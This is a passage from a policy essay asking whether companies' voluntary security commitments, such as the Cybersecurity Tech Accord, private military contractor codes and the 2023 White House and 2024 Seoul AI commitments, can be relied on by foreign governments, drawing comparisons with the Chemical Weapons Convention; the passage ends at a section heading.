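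Companies would sign a pledge alongside the states. Smith compared their role to that of the Red Cross, promised "100 percent defense and zero percent offense", and said the industry should become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland". According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft publishes new documents that continue to shape proposed convention*, Microsoft then issued three papers, on the convention, the companies' pledge and the investigating body. The second, *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace*, turned the industry norms into six objectives. In it, Microsoft still called on governments to adopt the convention, so it was offering the companies' pledge to accompany a treaty rather than replace one.

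In April 2017 Smith welcomed a declaration by the G7 countries but conceded that a convention "will take time". The following month the WannaCry malware infected as many as 200,000 computers in 150 countries and, according to Kilovaty, led British health services to cancel almost 7,000 appointments. Smith took the proposal to the United Nations in Geneva that November. By 1 December a post listed on Microsoft's *digital geneva convention* page recommended norms as a way to make progress toward the convention, which brought the company closer to its 2016 position.

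### Why no treaty followed

States never adopted the convention. There is little direct evidence of why, but Hurel and Lobato report in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* that governments pointed to the many initiatives already under way and struggled to see what a convention would add. Other sceptics replied that insecure software was to blame for some of the vulnerabilities.

The timing was also poor, because in 2017 a UN group of government experts that had agreed on several earlier reports failed to agree on a new one. Kilovaty blames geopolitical differences and cites the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who argued in 2011 that states disagree about what the problem is as well as what to outlaw. The convention would also have demanded the most from the states with the strongest cyber forces, which would have had to hand over useful flaws and accept a body that could publicly accuse them. Charney and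 colleagues had expected governments to resist such a body.

States have since pursued other treaties. More than 70 signed a UN treaty on cybercrime in Vietnam in October 2025. Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have proposed a treaty on the security of information technology, and its supporters argue that only binding law can deal with the risks. Microsoft asked for binding law in 2017, but the companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord oppose the proposed treaty because it would give governments sweeping powers over the internet and data.

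### The text of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord

On 17 April 2018, 34 companies went ahead without the states and signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which is the name of both the text and the coalition behind it. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* lists Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Dell among the founders, and Microsoft's *A joint pledge to protect everyone online* (2018) adds European firms such as Nokia, SAP and BT. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* links the timing to the stalled UN talks.

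Under the Accord's four principles, the signatories will protect all their users and customers everywhere, oppose cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises, help users and developers to protect themselves, and work with each other and like-minded groups. The second principle comes closest to an arms control pledge, as the signatories promise there that they "will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere".

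The promise became narrower before companies signed it. In November 2017, Smith still wanted companies to refuse to help any government attack anyone, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017).

| Date | Where the promise appears | Whom companies would not help to attack |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Charney and colleagues | Any customer |
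| February 2017 | Smith, speech in San Francisco | Customers anywhere, whichever government asks |
| 2017 | Microsoft, policy paper | The information infrastructure of any customer anywhere |
| November 2017 | Smith, quoted by CyberScoop | Anyone anywhere |
| April 2018 | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Innocent citizens and enterprises |

This change matters most to governments, which are also customers. A defence ministry might run its offices on a signatory's software. Under Microsoft's 2017 wording, the company could not help another government attack the ministry. The Accord's promise not to help with attacks covers only citizens and enterprises, and the ministry is neither. The signatories also promise to protect their products against tampering and exploitation, and to "strive" to protect all customers, including governments. Giving an attacker a secret flaw in the software might break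 the promise about products. Renting computing power to the attacker would be harder to count as a breach of either promise.

The Accord does not define "innocent" or name anyone to decide who qualifies. It does not define "cyberattack" either, so a signatory could argue that copying files without damaging anything is espionage and falls outside the promise.

In its 2017 paper, Microsoft also wanted companies to issue patches to all users at the same time and to refuse to traffic in flaws for offensive purposes. Neither of these more concrete commitments appears in the Accord in those terms. A foreign government could have tested the first by comparing when patches arrived. Perhaps the text had to be looser to suit 34 companies with different customers.

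The coalition's summaries are broader than its text. *Building a Voice for Peace and Security Online* (2023), by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's secretariat, describes a commitment not to participate in offensive cyber operations, without the text's reference to innocent targets. Yet in its *Tech Accord reflections and comments on Geneva Dialogue background document*, the coalition asked the drafters of a document on responsible behaviour to quote its specific principles instead of a "broader shorthand commitment". A government deciding whether to rely on the Accord should also use the specific principles.

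### How the coalition checks its members

The coalition grew quickly from 34 signatories in 2018 to 79 in 2019 and 144 in 2020, then more slowly to 151 in 2021 and 155 in 2022. Its secretariat counted 156 in April 2023, but its 2026 report gives the total as 150 in one place and more than 150 in another. About 60% of the signatories are in North America, 30% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 5% each in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. Most Asian competitors of the American members have therefore made no commitments under the Accord.

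A secretariat organises events, responds to government consultations and publishes an annual report. The 2026 report is the eighth. These reports fulfil the Accord's only accountability clause, a promise to "report publicly on our progress". The Accord has no procedure for hearing complaints or for judging or expelling members, and no penalty for a breach.

The reports mostly describe activities. The five-year report counts 36 blog posts by signatories, 19 industry events, 19 training webinars, and 43 consultation responses and statements. It comes closest to checking members' conduct when it records that 100 signatories adopted policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw and what the company will do about it. These policies must be public to work, so anyone can check whether a company has one.

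Since 2023 the coalition has also published a "thermometer" that rates cyber conflict in the world, not its members. A reading of 100 degrees or more means cyber warfare, and the 2023 reading was 100. In 2026 the secretariat judged that conditions had worsened but set the reading at 95, lower than in 2025. It explained in a footnote that it had adjusted the scale because cyber operations had become a regular part of war. The secretariat disclosed the change, but an AI company could adjust its "stated level of danger" in the same way without saying so.

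Recent wars could have tested the promise not to help governments attack. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord secretariat describes American cyber operations in the war on Iran and in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and notes that several governments have adopted more offensive strategies. Some of the largest signatories are American. But the 2026 report contains no finding on whether any signatory helped with these operations or refused to, or on any member's conduct in other matters. The absence of findings is not evidence that a member broke the promise, and it is only very weak evidence that all of them kept it.

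Such silence is stronger evidence when breaches come to light more often. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular member has broken the promise. If 90% of breaches become public, hearing of no breach by that member should lower the estimate to about 1%. If half become public, it should fall to about 5%. If none do, it should stay at 10%, however many annual reports the coalition publishes.

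### Makers of norms and digital Switzerlands

Hurel and Lobato see Microsoft as a norm entrepreneur, meaning an actor that tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of behaviour. In the theory they draw on, entrepreneurs first win over some states, those states put pressure on others, and eventually people take the norm for granted, though many norms never get that far. Companies that promote norms usually start by regulating themselves and hope that their peers will copy them. Microsoft did this too, but also set up a diplomacy team and tried to change how states behave. Hurel and Lobato think Microsoft may have set a precedent for other companies, but they do not claim that it succeeded.

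Kilovaty fears this influence, arguing that technology companies are becoming lawmakers without the accountability or democratic legitimacy that people expect of legislators. If states follow the companies' norms and regard them as obligatory, the norms can become customary international law. That would be a real achievement for the companies, but the law would bind states, so a company could help write it without becoming any more reliable itself.

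Eichensehr (2019), in *Digital Switzerlands*, reads Smith's comparison with Switzerland as claiming that technology companies are on a par with governments and neutral between them. Both claims are partly true. Some companies have about as many users as China has people, and some have more money than Switzerland. Their arguments also echo the law of neutrality, under which a neutral state must not favour one side in a conflict, and the warring parties must not attack or use its facilities. But the companies have no territory or sovereignty, and governments can compel them wherever they operate. Neutrality can also lead a company to do nothing when a government attacks its users.

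Eichensehr also describes how quickly the companies' stance has changed. Critics once accused Yahoo and Google of complicity in human rights abuses by foreign governments. The companies then began to resist foreign governments and, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, sometimes the United States too. This history supports the commercial argument, since the companies resisted their own government only after a leak had made customers suspicious, but it also supports Eichensehr's warning that they "could easily switch back".

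The coalition's recent political positions make its neutrality harder to believe. In its 2026 report, it names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran among the most active sponsors of cyberattacks, and urges defenders to prepare before states such as China and Russia develop AI tools like Mythos. The coalition also criticizes Western governments. It objects to offensive cyber strategies in general and points out that spyware companies are still present in the United States, France and Germany. Companies can also condemn attackers and still protect customers everywhere. Even so, a Chinese ministry would have reason to doubt that the signatories would treat it like any other customer.

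Access Now, which defends the rights of internet users, supported several of the principles but criticised the Accord in *A Digital Rights Approach to the Tech Accord* (2018). It objected that the signatories, unlike members of the Global Network Initiative, had not committed to assess their own efforts. It called for "binding and enforceable legal mechanisms", because self-regulation gives users too little oversight and too few remedies. It also opposed a single body for identifying attackers, which it expected to struggle against political pressure, and preferred common standards of evidence that many organisations could apply.

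Charney and colleagues had already answered the demand for binding law by arguing that rules written before anyone has experience with them may do harm. Access Now partly agreed, at least about states, because it thought an overarching treaty might be less effective than pressing willing governments to follow existing norms. The companies' position on self-assessment is weaker. They can point to their annual reports, but those reports do not assess individual members, and eight years was long enough to add an assessment.

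### Influencing states and giving them something to rely on

Companies have had some success in joining the discussions where states make promises. The coalition endorsed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French initiative separate from the 2026 Paris Call on AI, and helped chair one of its working groups. It also advised on the code of practice for states that Britain and France launched in April 2025 to curb misuse of commercial hacking tools, recommending independent oversight and a standard reporting format.

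It is harder to establish whether this changed what states promised, because governments might have written much the same texts anyway. In the year before April 2023, members of a UN working group on state behaviour repeatedly voted to exclude the coalition and other outside groups from formal meetings. Better promises also do not guarantee better conduct. A Ukrainian study cited in the coalition's 2026 report found little evidence that any government had changed its behaviour after joining the Anglo-French code.

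The Accord made a promise but barely tried to make it one that states can rely on. The signatories did not ask governments to give up anything in return. A government could still rely on the promise, for instance by closing a costly programme to replace foreign software in its ministries. It would save money if the promise held, but an enemy might read its files for years if it failed. The Accord gives the government no way to estimate how likely the promise is to hold, and does not clearly cover its ministries.

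The companies could have fixed much of this without any state's help. They could have kept the 2017 wording, promised simultaneous patches, appointed an outside auditor, and deposited money that a member would lose if it broke its commitments. The Accord therefore shows how little 34 companies were willing to promise when they wrote the terms themselves, but it does not prove that companies are unable to make reliable commitments.

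The companies could not have removed their exposure to their own governments, a worry that Microsoft has since tried to ease with promises to European governments. The 2016 proposal to pair company promises with state promises was meant to help, because a state that had promised not to demand a backdoor would have broken its word by ordering a company to build one. The companies made their promises in 2018, in weaker terms than Microsoft had proposed, but the states never made theirs.

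## The view that a state must stand behind the company: military contractors and chemical plants

Microsoft's 2016 plan called for promises from both companies and states, but only companies made them. If a state must stand behind the company, the states' promises were the ones that mattered, because a foreign government has little reason to act on a company's promise unless the company's home state will answer for it.

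A state can control a company by licensing it, inspecting it, making good conduct a condition of a contract, or prosecuting its staff. But foreign governments have no claim against that state unless it also owes them something, either under a treaty or under the general law on when a state is responsible for private conduct. The two main precedents differ in how much governments promised each other. After 2007, they tightened control over private military contractors but promised each other very little about them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they promised each other a great deal about private plants and used domestic law to carry out those commitments.

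### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private people and companies do. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which are not a treaty but are often followed by courts, set out the exceptions. Article 5 covers bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that guards prisoners. Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

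State control is hard to prove. The United States financed, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat their abuses as American acts because it had not seen proof that the United States had effective control of the operations. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of overall control. The International Law Commission played down the conflict in its commentary, noting that the tribunal was dealing with the criminal responsibility of individuals. It thought that each case would depend on its facts.

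Holding government contracts or obeying regulations would therefore not usually make an AI company's home state responsible for the company's actions. If the company released a forbidden model against its government's wishes, a rival state could not treat the release as the government's act. If the government had ordered the release, the rival could treat it that way, but would still have to identify a promise or rule that the government had broken.

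The law of outer space is stricter. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space and the United States wanted to let them in. They compromised on Article VI of the 1967 treaty, which appears in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*. It makes each state responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state. If an American satellite company does something the treaty forbids, other governments can hold the United States responsible without showing that Washington directed it.

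This rule does not by itself give a state's regulators any power over companies. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that American agencies cannot use Article VI to block private missions. If Montgomery is right, the United States could be responsible for a mission that none of its regulators had the power to stop.

### Blackwater and Nisour Square

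On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company working for the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. By the Iraqi government's count, they killed 17 civilians. Blackwater said its convoy had come under attack, but FBI investigators found at least 14 of the killings unjustified.

The industry had already tried to regulate itself. *Accountability and private security contractors* (Waller, 2007) reports that the International Peace Operations Association, a trade body whose members had included Blackwater, had been setting standards of conduct since before the Iraq war. Waller also notes that the association had to explain Blackwater's work to the public because the State Department had placed the company under a gag order. The government was therefore limiting what outsiders could learn about a company it was supposed to oversee.

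Iraq could not prosecute the guards because the American-led authority that governed the country until June 2004 had issued Order 17, which gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi law for acts under their contracts. Iraq therefore depended on the United States to punish a company that the United States employed. The State Department let Blackwater resume road escorts within days and renewed its contract in 2008. Iraq gained more influence in January 2009, when an agreement with the United States ended immunity for most American contractors. It refused Blackwater an operating licence that month, and the company lost its main Baghdad contract later in the year.

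American prosecutors took seven years to win convictions at trial. A judge dismissed the first case in December 2009 because prosecutors had relied on statements that State Department investigators had compelled the guards to make. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and in October 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the murder conviction and the other three guards' sentences. Another jury convicted the first guard of murder in December 2018. On 22 December 2020, President Trump pardoned all four. UN human rights experts said the pardons violated American obligations under international law, but Iraq had no practical way to contest them.

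Blackwater changed its name to Xe Services in 2009 and to Academi in 2011. Its founder stepped down as chief executive in 2009 and as chairman when investors bought the company in 2010, according to *Erik Prince*, an online biography. In 2014 Academi and Triple Canopy, the rival that had taken over its Baghdad contract, came under the same holding company, Constellis. Anyone who had accepted a promise from Blackwater in 2007 would by then have been dealing with a renamed company that had different owners, managers and competitors. The State Department was the client throughout, so a promise from it would have been easier to trace.

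### A document for states and a code for companies

Switzerland and the ICRC had begun talks on military contractors before Nisour Square. In September 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which explains how existing international law applies to contractors in armed conflict and adds more than 70 good practices. It creates no new obligations. It covers the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the company's home state, and it states that a state cannot escape its own legal duties by hiring a contractor. *Certifying Private Security Companies* (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019) reports that 54 states had endorsed the document by 2018.

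The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers followed in November 2010 and applies to the companies themselves. Buzatu (2015), in *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers*, traces it to incidents in which contractors injured civilians and were hard to hold to account. Companies that adopt it accept limits on the use of force and rules on detention, vetting, training, weapons and complaints. The code applies only in "complex environments", where disaster or conflict has badly weakened the state. Civil society groups wanted a wider scope, but the industry prevailed.

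By 2013, 708 companies had signed the Code. Signing did not lead to inspections, and the body meant to enforce the Code, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), started work only that year. In 2018, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt counted 92 member companies. Mergers and closures explain some of the difference, but many companies were probably willing to promise good conduct but not to have it checked.

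### How the Association works

ICoCA's *The Articles of Association* divides members into companies, governments and civil society organisations. Each group elects four of the 12 directors. A company can begin as an affiliate or a transitional member. Transitional members have passed a review of their policies and have promised to earn certification by a set date. ICoCA (2024) gave the Ugandan firm NEC Security Services this status in August 2024, with certification due by the end of 2026.

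To become certified, a company first pays a commercial auditor to assess it against an industry standard such as ISO 18788. ICoCA then asks for extra information on human rights and, if satisfied, certifies the company for three years. Members must assess their own performance every year, and ICoCA can visit them in the field.

Anyone can complain to ICoCA if they have suffered harm or have reason to believe that a company has broken the Code or is about to. ICoCA usually directs the complainant to the company's own grievance procedure, and reviews that procedure if the complainant calls it unfair or inaccessible. The board can then recommend mediation or corrective action, but it cannot order the company to pay compensation. A company that refuses reasonable corrective action or does not cooperate in good faith risks having its membership suspended or terminated.

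Board decisions normally need eight votes, including at least two from each group, so three of the four industry directors can block a decision that all the others support. In April 2026, the board could not adopt any resolutions at a meeting because too few industry directors attended (ICoCA 2026).

The table gives figures from four of the yearly summaries on ICoCA's website.

| Year | Complaints received | Of which against member companies | Memberships ended |
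|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| 2022 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 10 | 1 |

The summaries give a reason for six of the 18 memberships that ended in those years. ICoCA (2022) attributed three to missing self-assessments and two to a failure to cooperate in good faith, and ICoCA (2023) attributed one to a lack of good faith. Ten complaints against members in 2025 is a small number for an association whose companies work in about 100 territories. The companies may behave well, but people living near a guarded mine or checkpoint may not know that ICoCA exists.

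### How contracts and laws give the Code force

Suspension from a voluntary association would worry most companies only if their clients cared. According to ICoCA, the US State Department has required its Worldwide Protective Services contractors, who guard American diplomats, to hold ICoCA certification or affiliation since 2013. The tender notice *Worldwide Protective Services III*, on BidNet Direct, excludes bidders that ICoCA has suspended or terminated and requires subcontractors that provide security to be members in good standing. ICoCA cannot fine a company, but under these rules a company it suspends can lose its largest client.

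Article 7 of Switzerland's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) requires companies covered by the Act to sign the version of the Code dated 9 November 2010. If the Code changes, a federal department decides whether the new version applies, and it may not accept a change that conflicts with the Act, so the industry cannot weaken its legal duties by rewriting the Code. The Act also bans Swiss companies from taking part in combat abroad, and the government can prohibit other activities if a company has committed serious human rights violations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Swiss law banning private, military & security companies from engaging in combat*.

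These requirements appear to be the main reason ICoCA has grown. ICoCA (2025) reported 177 companies at the end of October 2025 (85 certified, 22 transitional and 70 affiliates), and by April 2026 there were 189. The secretariat told the board that tender requirements drove most of the growth, especially in Iraq and Somalia, and that clients accounted for about 90% of demand. Some of those clients are private. For example, every security company working on the East African oil pipeline that TotalEnergies is helping to build must be an ICoCA member.

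### What evaluations found, and who stays outside

From February to September 2018, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt monitored the websites of the 16 companies that ICoCA had certified for work on land. They looked only for things that the standards require companies to publish, such as a human rights policy and a way for outsiders to complain. No company met every requirement, and one met none. Two had no accessible complaints procedure for outsiders. Some had removed policies or certificates that had once been public. Yet ICoCA had never suspended a company for breaking the Code.

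MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt blame how the system divides the work. Companies pay the auditors, who compete for a small number of clients and keep their methods secret. ICoCA largely accepts the auditors' certificates because companies and governments had pressed it not to duplicate the audits. They did not observe how guards behaved in the field, and ICoCA has doubled in size since their study. But if companies neglect the rules that anyone can check online, they may well neglect the others.

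A later review was limited in a different way. After UN experts alleged human rights violations at Barrick's North Mara mine in Tanzania, ICoCA visited in December 2024 and interviewed guards, managers, police and local people. It found no credible evidence against the certified company that guards the mine. But it had no authority to investigate the public security forces there, so it could not determine whether they had committed abuses.

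Certification also covers less than a foreign government might assume. In February 2025, ICoCA (2025) recertified Triple Canopy, Academi's sister company, until January 2028, but only for security services in Iraq and Kuwait. It certified that the company's "systems and policies" met the Code's principles, but made no finding about how every guard had behaved.

Most governments have not joined ICoCA. It had three government members in 2017 and ten in April 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The secretariat admitted to the board that years of effort to recruit more had brought limited results. China is not a member, although a Chinese company, Hanwei International, is. Smaller subcontractors also remain a weak point, and ICoCA has made their relationship with large certified companies a priority.

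Russia has not endorsed the Montreux Document, and its state-linked forces have stayed outside the Code. The Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries while Russian officials denied that the state controlled it. Russian law did not recognise private military companies. In June 2023, after Wagner's brief mutiny, Vladimir Putin said that the state had fully financed the group. The defence ministry later moved much of Wagner's African operation into its own force, the Africa Corps. Denying control had helped Russia because other governments had to prove control before they could hold it responsible for Wagner's actions. Under the Nicaragua ruling, financing alone would not have made Russia responsible, but the Africa Corps is part of the state because it belongs to the defence ministry.

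### Private chemical plants under a treaty between states

Only states are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and each must bind its private firms by law. A chemical plant therefore owes its duties under the convention to its own government and none directly to a foreign one.

A private factory might make 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. Manufacturers use it in inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 2, for chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some peaceful uses.

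1. The factory makes more than one tonne a year, so national law requires it to report its production to the national authority, the office that each member must set up for the treaty.
2. The national authority sends the declaration to the OPCW in The Hague.
3. The factory also makes more than ten tonnes a year, so the OPCW can inspect it. The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors can stay for up to 96 hours.
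4. Government officials accompany the inspectors, who compare the plant with its declaration and check that it has not made warfare agents or diverted chemicals.
5. The inspectors report to the OPCW. If the factory has refused them entry, the OPCW pursues the government, because the government made the promise.

The rules are lighter for chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of many plastics. The OPCW can inspect only plants that make more than 200 tonnes of such a chemical a year. It must give 120 hours' notice, and an inspection can last no more than 24 hours.

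A government that suspects another member can also request a challenge inspection. The other member cannot refuse, and the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). But no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and may face an inspection in return. Governments have less power under the code for military contractors. A government that belongs to ICoCA can ask for a field review of a company, but the executive director may decline and the board can stop the review.

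The chemical industry helped design this system. In the 1980s Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and some of the ingredients and equipment came from Western companies. In 1989 the public learned that the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. Other companies feared for their reputations and expected tighter export controls. At a conference in Canberra that September, industry representatives supported a ban and offered to help with the negotiations. Companies then advised on what inspectors could see without learning trade secrets, and some opened their plants for trial inspections. The thresholds, time limits and confidentiality rules reflect their concerns.

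The Convention also made staying out expensive for a country, because members restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate was considering ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose $600 million a year in sales if the country did not join. Ratification cost the companies little by comparison, because few of them wanted to make chemical weapons.

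Other industries have been less willing to accept inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Drug companies had lobbied against inspections because inspectors could learn a lot from the organisms and processes in a laboratory. An industry's support for inspection therefore depends on what it would have to reveal as well as what it would have to give up.

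### When the state behind the company gains from a breach

State backing works best when a company wants to cheat but its government wants it to comply. It fails when the government also wants to break the commitment. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The other members suspended some of its rights, but no system for inspecting private plants could have helped, because the state itself was violating the treaty.

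A government that complies with the treaty may still want to keep inspectors out of some places. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on the ground that it may threaten national security. The Senate had also insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. Because the United States controls inspectors' access to plants, it can obstruct the treaty as well as enforce it.

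Contractors often do work their home state wants done, which makes the conflict of interest worse. In 2025 American private contractors guarded food distribution sites in Gaza for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which worked with the Israeli government. In June, the International Commission of Jurists (2025), a human rights organisation, published a letter that called the scheme "repeatedly deadly" and demanded that those involved stop. That same month the United States announced $30 million for the foundation, according to ICVA (2025), a network of aid organisations. American prosecutors could still have investigated the contractors, but their own government was funding the project.

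Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a company will try to break its promise over five years, and that an honest home state would stop four out of five attempts. The promise then has a 4% chance of failing. If the company's own commitment is sincere enough to cut the chance of an attempt to 5%, the chance of failure falls to 1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the home state will come to want the breach, in which case nothing will stop it. The promise then has about a 14% chance of failing without the company's commitment and about an 11% chance with it.

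Both figures fall short of the 90% that a rival needs when betrayal does nine times as much harm as success does good. Even perfect inspectors and a perfectly honest company could not raise the chance above 90%. To do better, the rival has to make the home state less likely to want the breach, for example by making a promise in return and withdrawing it after a breach. A treaty between states can do this, but a military contractor's code cannot.

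### What carries over to AI companies

Governments that buy AI could easily copy these tender requirements, because they can insist on good conduct without a new treaty. The requirements would probably have less force, though, because a company that guards embassies depends on a few clients, while a frontier AI company also sells to businesses and the public and might rather lose a government contract than give up a profitable model. Large private buyers could add their own requirements, as they have in the Ugandan oil industry, but would mostly care about risks to themselves.

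The Swiss approach suits AI policies that companies can rewrite. A legislature could require each company to follow the version of its safety policy published on a certain date and let a regulator decide whether later versions may replace it. This would prevent a company from weakening its policy just before it wanted to release a dangerous model. But it might discourage companies from promising much, and the home state could still change the law.

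Declarations and inspections would be easier to organise for AI in one respect, because there are only a few frontier companies but thousands of chemical plants. However, the OPCW can set a threshold in tonnes, and a model's dangerous capabilities have no such simple measure. A company can also copy a model far more easily than a plant can hide a production line. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need effective verification and rules that can change quickly with the technology. They also expect governments to accept only as much openness as they think the risk justifies.

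AI companies have less reason to welcome a ban than chemical companies had in 1989, because a chemical company could give up nerve gas and keep its whole business, while a banned model might be an AI company's best product. AI companies may still want a ban if it binds their competitors too. They also know better than any government what an inspector would need to see.

A rival state would benefit most from a clause like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which would make the home state responsible for its AI companies whether or not it had directed them. The home state could then no longer avoid responsibility by denying control, as Russia could with Wagner. The home state would need a licensing law before it accepted such a clause. Otherwise, as Montgomery's reading of the space treaty implies, it would be responsible for companies that its officials had no power to stop.

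## Whether AI companies have kept their promises to governments

No state has yet taken on that kind of responsibility for its AI companies. Since 2023, governments have instead collected voluntary promises from the companies. To judge the newest promises, a foreign government can look at whether companies kept the older ones, but researchers compiled that record mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

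### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. Before releasing their models, they would test them for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, with independent experts doing part of the testing, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises were to help people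 recognise AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises covered fewer models than a reader might assume. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), any promise about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than everything already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that was catching up could have released a model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and still have kept its word. The White House closed this gap in September by changing the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

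The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. PBS noted at the time, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments Biden's administration had obtained, so they still stand on paper.

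### How researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the companies had kept these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each of the 16 companies' blog posts, research papers, technical documents and policies up to 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator. It earned nothing if the documents fell short or if the researchers found none. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

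The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, so the other ten companies averaged no more than about 47%. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher. Membership in the Forum may have made companies more careful, but its members are also among the largest developers and probably already had more safety staff and more to publish.

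The companies' record on their commitment to secure model weights matters most to other states, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the company's permission and try to remove its safeguards. A company could therefore honestly refuse to release a dangerous model and still have it stolen. The 16 companies averaged 17% on the three indicators Wang and colleagues used for weight security, and eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Palantir. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned slightly more than half of the points available to them.

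The average is low partly because some of the eleven signatories that scored zero largely do not develop models and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same thing of companies with very different businesses. But even the five companies that scored above zero, which would interest a thief most, had published evidence for only about half of what they had promised.

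### Whether public disclosure is a fair measure

The companies could object that they never promised to publish most of this, since only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company that describes in detail how it guards its weights may help people steal them, and it may not be allowed to reveal what it has told a government. A zero therefore means that researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise.

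Wang and colleagues accept this, but think the method is fair because the companies made their promises in public, say they favour transparency, and could disclose more without harming their security or profits. Scoring companies only on their own documents also lets each one control its score. But it can cause the opposite error, because a company could earn a point by describing a programme that barely works.

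A rival government can still learn something from a score of zero. Suppose that 80% of companies protect their weights well, that half of those publish proof of it, and that none of the other companies can. A company that publishes nothing then has a 67% chance of protecting its weights well. That is far from proof that the company broke its promise, but the chance is too low for a rival government to rely on if it has much more to lose than to gain.

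The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that was already testing its models in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, be tailored to the companies that make them, and require public proof, such as a report six months after signing.

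### The promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, met part of this standard because they had a deadline. The signatories included most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China, so American and Chinese companies had, unusually, made the same promise. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, but each company chose that level itself. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

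Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had one when they signed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days around the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published it in August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu had not published a framework when the summit opened. The commitments set no penalty for lateness, so the companies that missed the deadline lost little beyond some reputation.

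A company's published framework does not prove that the company would stop work on a valuable model if the framework required it, and no developer has publicly had to make that choice under its Seoul commitment. Outsiders can, however, check whether the company later rewrote the framework.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

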